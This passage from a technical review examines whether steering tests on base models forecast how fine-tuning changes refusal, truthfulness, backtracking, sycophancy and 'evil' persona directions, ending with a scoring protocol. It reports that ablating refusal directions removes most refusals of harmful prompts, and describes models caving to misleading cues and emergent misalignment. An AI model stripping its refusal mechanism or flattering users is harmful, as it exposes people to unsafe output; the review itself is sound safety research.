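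They conclude that the training objective, as well as the data, shapes refusal. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the reasoning examples contain extra text and ORPO used a different set of prompts. The models also ended up refusing at different rates, so some of the difference in direction may reflect how well each model learned to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, Llama gave unsafe answers 34.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after training on reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

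Labunets isolated one feature of the data, the first word of the refusal. Let u_k be the output vector for token k and p_k the probability the model gives it. If the training example begins with token r, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final activation is

Σ p_k u_k − u_r.

Gradient descent moves the activation the opposite way, toward u_r. The training examples all push it toward the same vector if every refusal in the dataset begins with "I", but in different directions if the openings vary.

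Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when all the rows lie along one line and grows as they spread out. If each row records only the first token of one refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. A dataset in which every refusal starts with "I" therefore scores 1, and one with four equally common first tokens scores 4.

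In the main test, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. He compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations on refused prompts spread over more directions, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed less of the refusal. The variety of openings therefore affected how concentrated the refusal mechanism was, even though the questions were the same and the refusal rates were similar.

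This result comes from one small model that could already refuse before the experiment. The same is true of Labunets's most direct evidence on claim 2. He took one gradient step toward a refusal on various prompts and measured how the activations changed. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the existing refusal direction, close to the 0.58 that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found for truthfulness. Steps toward other text moved the activations the opposite way along the refusal direction.

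If the result holds for other behaviors, the wording of the caution team's training answers could affect whether their forecast looks right. Suppose all the answers begin "The safe option". Many of the updates will then push the same way, and caution in the tuned model may appear to depend on one direction largely because of the dataset's wording. With more varied answers, the model might become just as cautious through several directions, even though the steering test before training would have been identical.

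## Base models compared with their released fine-tunes

Most of the refusal experiments began with models that already refused, but a test of the forecast has to begin with the model before fine-tuning. When developers release both a base model and the chat or reasoning model they built from it, researchers can find a direction in the base model, check whether it steers there, and then try it in the fine-tuned model.

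In the finished model, adding the direction shows whether later layers still respond to it (claim 3). Ablating it shows whether the behavior now depends on it, as one would expect if fine-tuning had moved activations along it (claim 2). Researchers have compared three behaviors in roughly this way, with three different results:

| Behavior | Base direction added to the base model | Base direction added to the tuned model |
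|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Works | Works as well as the tuned model's own |
| Refusal (Llama 3.1) | Works | Hardly works |
| Backtracking | Fails | Works |

### Truthfulness carries over

Du and colleagues computed truthfulness directions in Llama-3.1-8B and two models fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned models were Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama, and Tulu-3-SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The three models' directions had high cosine similarity.

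To test steering, the researchers had each model label statements such as "The city of Paris is in China" as TRUE or FALSE, after four labeled examples. Let P be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over false statements. The effect of pushing the model toward TRUE is

(P with steering − P) / (1 − P),

which is the share of the possible change that steering achieves. If P rises from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.8 = 0.9. A matching formula covers pushing true statements toward FALSE. In the results below, each direction comes from the other five topics.

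| Topic | Base model, own direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction did slightly better than Instruct's own direction on five of the six topics, and it matched Tulu-3-SFT's own direction to within 0.02. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

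This is good evidence for claim 3 but little evidence for or against claim 2. The base model could already label these statements, and the experiment did not measure whether post-training moved activations along the direction. The table would look the same if post-training had not affected the direction at all. A better test would use a behavior that post-training changed a lot.

### Refusal mostly does not

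Refusal is one such behavior. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, while the Instruct model refused 98%. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions using much the same method as Arditi and colleagues. They tested the directions by adding them on 100 harmless prompts and ablating them on 100 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless refused, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful refused, unsteered | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
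|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1% | 59% | – | 21% | 17% | – |
| Tulu-3-SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 87% |

Steering the Llama base model raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, but Instruct hardly responds to the same direction and refuses almost as often without it. The two models' own refusal directions also had very low cosine similarity. A team that had steered only the base model would have forecast that fine-tuning would strengthen this direction, which doesn't fit these results.

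In the base model, ablating the direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, so the direction was sufficient for refusal but not clearly necessary. A team that had run both steering and ablation tests would have been less confident in its forecast.

Results for Tulu-3-SFT are mixed. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than in the base model, but ablating that direction had no effect. The ablation result is hard to interpret because removing Tulu's own direction still left 79% of refusals, so something else seems to sustain refusal in this model.

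The base direction affects Tulu-3-SFT much more than Instruct. Different developers tuned the two models separately from the same base, as *Many Biases, One Circuit* notes, so any difference between their recipes could explain the gap between 85% and 8%. Du and colleagues suggest that preference optimization made Instruct less prone to refuse, which would explain the gap, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because Tulu-3-SFT is not an earlier stage of Instruct.

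The vectors may also have been too short for Instruct, since each was added at its original length. This can't explain the ablation result, because ablation doesn't depend on the vector's length.

### The same question in reverse

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had studied the same Qwen and Gemma models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Three base models, including LLaMA 1 7B, refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers then applied directions from the chat models to the base models. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the direction increased refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. They concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism the base models already used.

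Both studies can be right. Suppose a base model has a direction r that triggers refusal and another direction s that mostly tracks dangerous topics but also raises refusal a little. The base model often answers harmful requests, so the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is mostly s. The chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so the same calculation gives r. The chat direction then works in both models, while the base direction works poorly in the chat model. Fine-tuning has only reweighted an existing direction by strengthening r, but the team's steering test picked out s instead.

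LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna, the chat model built from it, do not fit this account as well. Adding either model's direction to the base model increased refusals, though the base direction often made it claim that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Ablation failed in the base model. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction worked but ablating the base direction did not. Fine-tuning may have replaced the existing mechanism with a different one here.

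LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three whose developers collected their web text before ChatGPT's release. Later pretraining data may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, was pretrained partly on instruction data. If a "base" model has already had some chat training, finding a chat-like refusal direction in it is less surprising, and comparing it with its fine-tune will tend to favor reweighting.

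Transfer can also fail in the other direction. Du and colleagues copied activations carrying factual knowledge between base and tuned models. Copying from base to tuned almost always worked, but copying from tuned to base often failed. Together, these results suggest that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

### Prompt format and the choice of token

The base direction may have failed in Instruct because the researchers measured it under different conditions. They prompted the Llama base model with a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, but used the official chat template for Instruct. Gemma's base model needed a modified template because it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with the original. Qwen's base model worked with the unmodified chat template, and the base direction transferred best in Qwen. Ablating that direction cut the chat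 model's refusals from 85% to 13%, although Du and colleagues count this as a failure. With only three model families, the matching format and Qwen's possible exposure to instruction data explain its better transfer equally well.

The Llama directions also came from different token positions, the base model's from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, which is about where the request ends in the plain layout, and Instruct's from the last token. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request reflect whether it is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt reflect whether the model will refuse. The base direction may therefore be mostly a harmfulness direction. That would help explain the low cosine similarity in Llama, but not the result in Gemma, where both directions came from the last token and transfer still largely failed.

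Random variation in the prompts is a less likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed refusal directions on resampled prompts for three model families, and the cosine similarities between the resulting directions stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of fine-tuned Qwen3 models. However, a direction that is stable under resampling can still represent something other than refusal.

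Prompt format can greatly change how a base model compares with its fine-tune. *Many Biases, One Circuit* measured how often models gave up a correct answer after a misleading cue, in plain text and in chat format. The table lists the base model's rate first and then the tuned model's, for questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
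| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |

For Gemma and Llama, tuning seems to reduce caving to a cue in plain text and to create it in chat format. But their base models rarely answer correctly in chat format even without a cue, so they have few correct answers to give up there. Refusal also varies with format. A follow-up in the comments on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* reports that Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain layout and 100% with Vicuna's system prompt.

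A better test of refusal would compute the base model's direction in several formats, including the chat template, at matching token positions. It would also contrast harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful ones it answers, so that the topic is less likely to dominate the vector. If the direction still failed in Instruct, the case against the forecast would be much stronger.

### Backtracking

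For refusal, the base direction worked before fine-tuning and mostly failed afterward. The reverse happened with backtracking, where a model changes course partway through a solution. Ward and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, work through 300 problems, and used GPT-4o to mark where it changed course. They then ran both the base model and the reasoning model on the text of those solutions. At layer 10 of each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each change of course and subtracted the overall average to get a backtracking direction.

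The base model's vector was about as good as the reasoning model's own at making the reasoning model backtrack. It did much better than several controls, including vectors built from sentences that stated deductions or set up the problem. It also did not work simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. The base vector did not favor such words when projected directly onto the vocabulary. Vectors from later layers favored them but steered less well.

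The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, but neither made the base model backtrack, so this is a case of fine-tuning repurposing an existing direction. The steering forecast doesn't apply here because steering the base model failed, but it would have been wrong to conclude from that failure that fine-tuning would need new directions.

The base vector came from the base model's activations on text that the reasoning model had written, so a team could compute such a vector before fine-tuning only if it already had examples of backtracking, perhaps in its training data. The steering measure also counted only the words "wait" and "hmm". A base model that reconsidered its answer in other words would have scored zero, so fine-tuning may have changed the words the model uses when it reconsiders more than whether it reconsiders.

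### Persona vectors across training

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, which lets researchers study much earlier stages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character named Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations for the two kinds of continuation.

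Usable vectors first appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector was near full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. Early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model.

Vectors from a single checkpoint also varied with the method used to elicit evil. Those elicited through character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but each raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, from about 2 without steering. So a base-model direction that still steers the model after post-training need not be the one that post-training used.

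The paper concludes that post-training only tunes the "volume" of a persona, which is close to reweighting. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. After preference optimization, steering with the evil or sycophancy vector at the same strength had less effect. Reinforcement learning caused little further change.

A weaker response to steering can result from either reweighting or repurposing. Suppose a model acts evil when its component along v exceeds 5. Before preference optimization the component is 0, so adding 6 is enough. If training reweights v, it might lower the starting component to −3 while later layers read v exactly as before. Adding 6 then gives only 3, and the model behaves well. If training repurposes v, the starting component might stay at 0 while later layers now need a component of 10, so adding 6 also fails. To tell these cases apart,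 researchers would have to measure each model's component along v before steering.

Whether early vectors kept working also depended on the model. In Apertus-8B, another open model, vectors for evil from before the 13-trillion-token point in pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, but vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

### A pretrained circuit that post-training strengthens

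*Many Biases, One Circuit* examines what changes inside the network between stages of training. The researchers first found attention heads that carry the effect of a misleading cue. In chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, resetting eight such heads to their output without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

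To test whether fine-tuning had built caving into such heads, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for six heads into Tulu-3-SFT. Three of the six usually attend most to the letter of the option the cue points to, and resetting any of the other three had reversed many of the changed answers. Tulu's caving rate rose only from 80% to between 81% and 82%. The relevant change must be elsewhere, perhaps in the information that reaches the heads.

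They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading cues. In chat format, the share of cued prompts on which it gave the suggested wrong answer rose from about 20% to between 86% and 94%. Resetting the eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the resulting changes of answer. A small amount of unrelated training had activated an existing mechanism, which is close to the definition of reweighting, although it concerns attention heads rather than a steering direction.

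Reinforcement learning further increased the cue's influence on the answer in 12 of 13 comparisons between the checkpoints just before and just after that stage. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggested an answer, the swap moved the cue's influence in each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

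The first control for this swap failed in Tulu because some random sets of layers had as large an effect. Those sets happened to include the layer with the most important head. A second control excluded the six middle layers and the layers containing the known heads, and every random set then moved the influence by less than 30% of the difference.

The result may not extend far beyond multiple-choice questions. When models answered trivia questions in their own words after a user stated a wrong belief, resetting the heads reversed only 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama. In Llama, resetting random heads reversed nearly as many. The prediction that fine-tuning will only reweight existing directions could therefore hold for some forms of sycophancy but not others.

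### What released models cannot show

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) focuses on base models because developers often don't disclose the data and methods used to train released chat models, which makes it hard to explain why those models refuse as they do. One released chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. If its refusal direction matched the base model's, the match might only mean that its developer had done little refusal training.

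The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model doesn't know the answer to. Released models learn the two kinds at different stages and from different data, which might explain a difference between the two refusal directions. The researchers therefore trained their own versions on one kind of refusal and then the other. Teaching safety refusals first produced models that refused unsafe requests but lost much of their general ability.

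A released chat model has learned many things besides the behavior under study, including a prompt format and a style of writing. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* showed that training on logic problems and general dialogue can rotate the refusal direction. The low cosine between the refusal directions of Llama's base and Instruct models may therefore have little to do with refusal training.

Some of the disagreement remains in a controlled setting, since all three training methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In Gemma, the three versions' directions became more alike in layers 13 to 21, and then some of them separated again. Even when the data is known, how much of the original direction seems to remain depends on the layer and the training method.

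A forecast based only on the starting model cannot account for differences between its fine-tunes. Tulu-3-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base, so a steering test on that base gives the same prediction for both. Yet adding the base refusal direction had ten times as much effect on one as on the other. The two recipes also led to different levels of sycophancy. On matched questions, a misleading cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Instruct than in Tulu's final model.

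Finally, researchers chose to study truthfulness, refusal and backtracking because these behaviors were interesting, and they mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These three cases can show that the forecast sometimes fails, but not how often. The caution team is in a better position than someone comparing released models because it knows its own training data and can set the prompt format and token position in advance.

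## Making and scoring the forecast before training

Most of the evidence comes from models that have already been fine-tuned. This evidence can show how fine-tuning worked in one case, but the caution team needs to know how often it would make a wrong prediction by relying on a successful steering test. To find out, someone has to record predictions before training and check them afterward. A few groups have done this, but they mostly predicted the tuned model's behavior rather than the mechanism behind it.

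### Predictions from the training data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, came closest to using steering itself as a forecast. They ran an untuned model on the training examples, averaged its activations at the last token of each, and added α times that average at every layer while the model answered test questions. Its answers served as the prediction. The training examples looked harmless, but the researchers had designed them to give the model a favorite animal, leader or place. For Qwen3-14B, these are the shares of answers that named the favorite:

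| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The third had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so that drop probably had little to do with the designed bias.

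The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. With the average from only four Reagan examples, the prediction was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and 0% at α = 3. A team that has not yet trained its model cannot know which prediction is most accurate. The method also forecasts only behavior, so even a perfect match would not show that fine-tuning had moved activations along the injected vector.

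Persona vectors offer a cheaper screen, which Lambert describes. For each training example, one compares the activations on the training answer with those on the untuned model's own answer, and measures the difference along a persona vector v:

v·(a_training − a_own).

A large positive value for sycophancy suggests that the example will make the model more sycophantic. The screen can catch examples that text-based filters miss. It forecasts a trait and a shift along one direction, but not whether the trait will depend on that shift. It can also fail to distinguish datasets, as it did with Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' two kinds of false data, which looked alike along every persona vector. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger shifts along an "evil" vector predict more evil behavior, but measuring those shifts requires the fine-tuned model,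 so they can't be used to make a forecast before training.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed significantly between the preferred and rejected answers in preference data. They treated each feature as a hypothesis about what the model would learn. The method led them to Dolci, a widely used open dataset that makes models trained on it easier to jailbreak. This too is a forecast of behavior, although it uses the model's internal features.

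Their theory could easily pass for support for the steering forecast. If training maximizes a reward r with a penalty of strength β for straying from the original model, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose the original picks the safe option 25% of the time, and the exponential factor is 9 for the safe option and 1 for the gamble. The tuned model then picks the safe option 75% of the time. This reweights answers, not directions. Any internal mechanism that produces the 75% satisfies the formula, including one that training built from nothing.

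The most careful scoring is in work that doesn't use the model's internals. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as sycophancy. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause in that model. The test questions covered models and datasets the forecaster had not seen, and the new models were stronger than the old ones.

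Only about 22% of the test questions had the answer "yes", so always saying "no" would be right 78% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the forecasters on a version of the test with equal numbers of both answers. Their best forecaster, which combined an AI auditor's reading of the dataset with three simpler signals, was right 69.7% of the time there and had an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always stating 22%. Frontier language models that guessed after reading a sample of the data had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

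The untuned model's rate of misbehavior was a poor predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than chance. The dataset mattered more than the model or the type of failure. A steering test uses the untuned model but not the training data, so it may leave out much of what determines the outcome.

### Predictions from the first step and from earlier activations

Besides blocking a subspace during training, Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first step of fine-tuning. For each test prompt, he took one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the margin M as the log probability of the first minus that of the second. If u is the direction of the first weight update, then

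R = ∇M·u

measures how fast that update moves the model toward the misaligned answer. Across 75 groups of prompts, R had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin had actually moved at checkpoints up to step 375.

Most of this correlation reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves, whatever the training data. The readings for insecure code and for the same code presented as course material had a correlation of 0.99, and the difference between them was only about 7% as large as what they shared. A first step on harmless chat data pointed toward misaligned answers even more than one on insecure code did. After tuning, models trained on insecure code wrote misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and models trained on the course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, although the first step had suggested that insecure code would produce more of them.

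So the reading predicts behavior, mainly which prompts are sensitive. A harder test would be to subtract the reading for the course version from the reading for insecure code and check whether the difference predicts how the two fine-tuned models differ.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary user questions through the model before fine-tuning it, and measured each prompt's activation along 150 random directions. In cross-validation, a regression on these measurements explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

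Fitting the regression requires scores from the tuned model, so it can predict scores for new questions but cannot forecast a run that has not happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that the activations are also the same whatever the training data, so they cannot explain why different datasets lead to different scores. The regression again predicts behavior, and random directions were enough for it to do so, so its predictions reveal little about which directions training will use.

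### Predicting the circuit

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, did try to forecast mechanism. They wanted to know which components of Mistral-7B would matter most for a task after fine-tuning. For each component, let E be its causal effect, meaning how much the output changes when its activation is swapped for one from an altered prompt. They fine-tuned the model very briefly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which gave a small weight change Δθ. Then they extrapolated to K times that change:

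E_tuned ≈ E + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)]·KΔθ.

S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights θ, so the formula multiplies the distance by the average of the slopes at the two ends. To check the forecast, they fully fine-tuned the model and found its 50 most important components. These are the shares of the 50 that each method identified:

| Task | Original model | After brief fine-tuning | Extrapolation |
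|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming who receives an object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The original circuit predicted the top 50 components poorly, missing about four-fifths of them. It still beat a random choice, which would match less than 2.5% because the model has more than 2,000 such components. The brief fine-tune was no better by itself. Extrapolation helped but still missed about two-thirds, and the researchers had chosen the range of K by comparing results with the fully tuned model. Judging these scores also requires a ceiling, such as the overlap between two full fine-tunes with different seeds. If that overlap were only 50%, a forecast that matched 36% would be rather good.

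*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that circuits shift during fine-tuning even on tasks the model has already mastered, with attention changing more than the MLPs. But its distance measure adds up the changes in every connection's strength. A connection that doubles from 1 to 2 counts as much as a new one that goes from 0 to 1, so amplifying existing connections alone would also produce a large distance.

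These experiments don't test the steering forecast, because they don't measure whether the directions that steered the original model carry the behavior in the tuned one. Their results don't refute it either, since new heads can write along old directions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* acknowledges a similar gap, in that it does not compare its edited models with models fine-tuned for brevity.

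### A protocol

To test the forecast properly, the caution team could first use the untouched model to fix the vector v, the layer, the dose and the threshold for success, with the controls that any steering test needs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) has a similar first step. It accepts a direction as "validated" only if steering reliably changes the behavior in question, and otherwise calls the behavior "unsteerable".

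*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sets numerical thresholds for such a rule. A language model judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. A trait was "steerable" if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points at the highest dose. It was "natural" if it already scored at least 70 and gained no more than 10, and most of the rest were "intractable". The team should exclude natural traits, because fine-tuning can add little to a behavior the model already shows.

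Next, still before training, the team decides what would count as reweighting. Three measurements on the tuned model can separate the main cases:

| | Activations shift along v | Ablating v removes the added caution | The same dose of v works as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repurposing | Either | Yes | No |
| Replacement | Little or none | No | Either |

For the first, the shift should be larger than the shift along v after fine-tuning on unrelated data, since directions drift anyway.

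The second should concern only the caution that training added. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log odds of the safe option from 0 to 3. With v ablated, the log odds are −0.5 in the original model and 1 in the tuned one. Ablation reduces the gain from 3 to 1.5, so half of it depended on v. The team might require that at least half the gain depend on v, but it has to choose this threshold before it sees the result.

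Log odds also help with the third measurement, because the probability of the safe option has little room to rise in a model that is already cautious. If a dose of v adds 2 to the log odds in both models, the later layers have responded equally, but the probability rises from 50% to 88% in the original model and only from 95% to 99% in the tuned one.

The forecast can also be checked against side effects. If steering with v also makes answers shorter, and fine-tuning works by strengthening v, the tuned model's answers should get shorter too, unless the training data discourage it. A team that only guessed "reweighting" would have no reason to predict shorter answers.

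When steering fails, the team has no working v to look for, but it still has to judge whether training reweighted an existing direction. It can compute a direction from the tuned model and try it in the original. Zeng and colleagues did this for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model refused to write evil examples, so they could not compute a vector from it, but a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original. Because such a direction comes from the tuned model, a shift along it is not evidence of reweighting, and the team has to rely on ablation and dose. The team should do the same when v steered well but failed the three measurements, because training may have reweighted some other existing direction. It can then report separately whether training used v and whether it used any existing direction.

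The team then fine-tunes with several random seeds and preferably more than one training recipe. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability methods find in a tuned model depends strongly on how it was trained. When the researchers regenerated the training data with a different pipeline, the resulting models were harder to interpret and the ranking of training methods changed. Five runs that train caution still count as one behavior in the final score, because they share a single steering test.

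Finally, the team repeats the measurements with random directions. If many of those also pass as reweighting, the test is too easy. Setting the thresholds in advance makes failures clear. For example, Nadaf had required his blocked model to keep its narrow skill to within 5 points, and reported that the model lost the skill entirely.

### Scoring twenty behaviors

As an invented example, suppose the team runs this protocol on 20 behaviors. For 15 of them, fine-tuning only reweights existing directions. Steering succeeds on 14 of those 15, but also on 4 of the other 5.

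| | Only reweighting | Something more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Steering fails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The forecast is "reweighting" when steering succeeds and "something more" when it fails. It is right 15 times, 14 when steering succeeds and once when it fails. Always answering "reweighting", which requires no steering, is also right 15 times.

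The likelihood ratio shows how much a successful test should change the team's mind. It compares how often steering succeeds in the two groups:

(14/15) / (4/5) ≈ 1.17.

Before the test, the odds of reweighting are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.17 gives 3.5 to 1, so successful steering raises the probability from 75% to 78%. The increase is small because steering succeeds in nearly every case.

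A steering failure would change the forecast more than a success. Its likelihood ratio is (1/15) / (1/5), or one-third, which lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, though that estimate is based on only two behaviors. If the team states 78% after each success and 50% after each failure, its Brier score is 0.181, compared with 0.188 for always stating 75%.

### Why failures and hard cases matter

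If steering succeeds on every behavior in a study, the steering forecast is the same as the constant guess, so the two will score the same however many behaviors are tested. A study of ordinary personality traits could easily have this problem. On Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues labeled 28 of their 53 traits steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. Researchers who publish only their successful vectors create the same problem.

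The five behaviors where fine-tuning did more than reweight existing directions matter just as much, but five is too few for a reliable estimate. Successful steering would raise the probability of reweighting to 82% if steering had failed on one more of them, but lower it to 74% if steering had worked on all five.

Adding easy cases would make the forecast look better without making it more useful. If the team adds 15 tasks such as learning an invented cipher, where it is obvious that steering will fail and fine-tuning will have to build something new, the forecast is right on 30 of 35 behaviors and the likelihood ratio rises to 4.7. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right on 20. But the forecast is no more accurate on the original 20 behaviors, which are the kind the team was unsure about. It would be more useful to add hard cases, where steering works but fine-tuning may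 still do something other than reweight existing directions. Refusal in Llama 3.1 may be one, since the direction that steered the base model hardly worked in the Instruct model.

Before skipping a detailed analysis of the tuned model, the team might want to be 95% sure of reweighting, or odds of 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 3 to 1, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. If steering still succeeds on 14 of every 15 reweighted behaviors, it can succeed on at most about 15% of the others. To show that with 95% confidence, the team would need to see steering fail on all of about 20 such behaviors, which would rule out success rates above 14%. At the invented base rate, finding 20 of them would take about 80 behaviors. The team could test fewer by deliberately choosing behaviors it expects to be hard, since the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many of each kind it tests. It would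 then have to combine that ratio with the base rate for the behaviors it actually trains.
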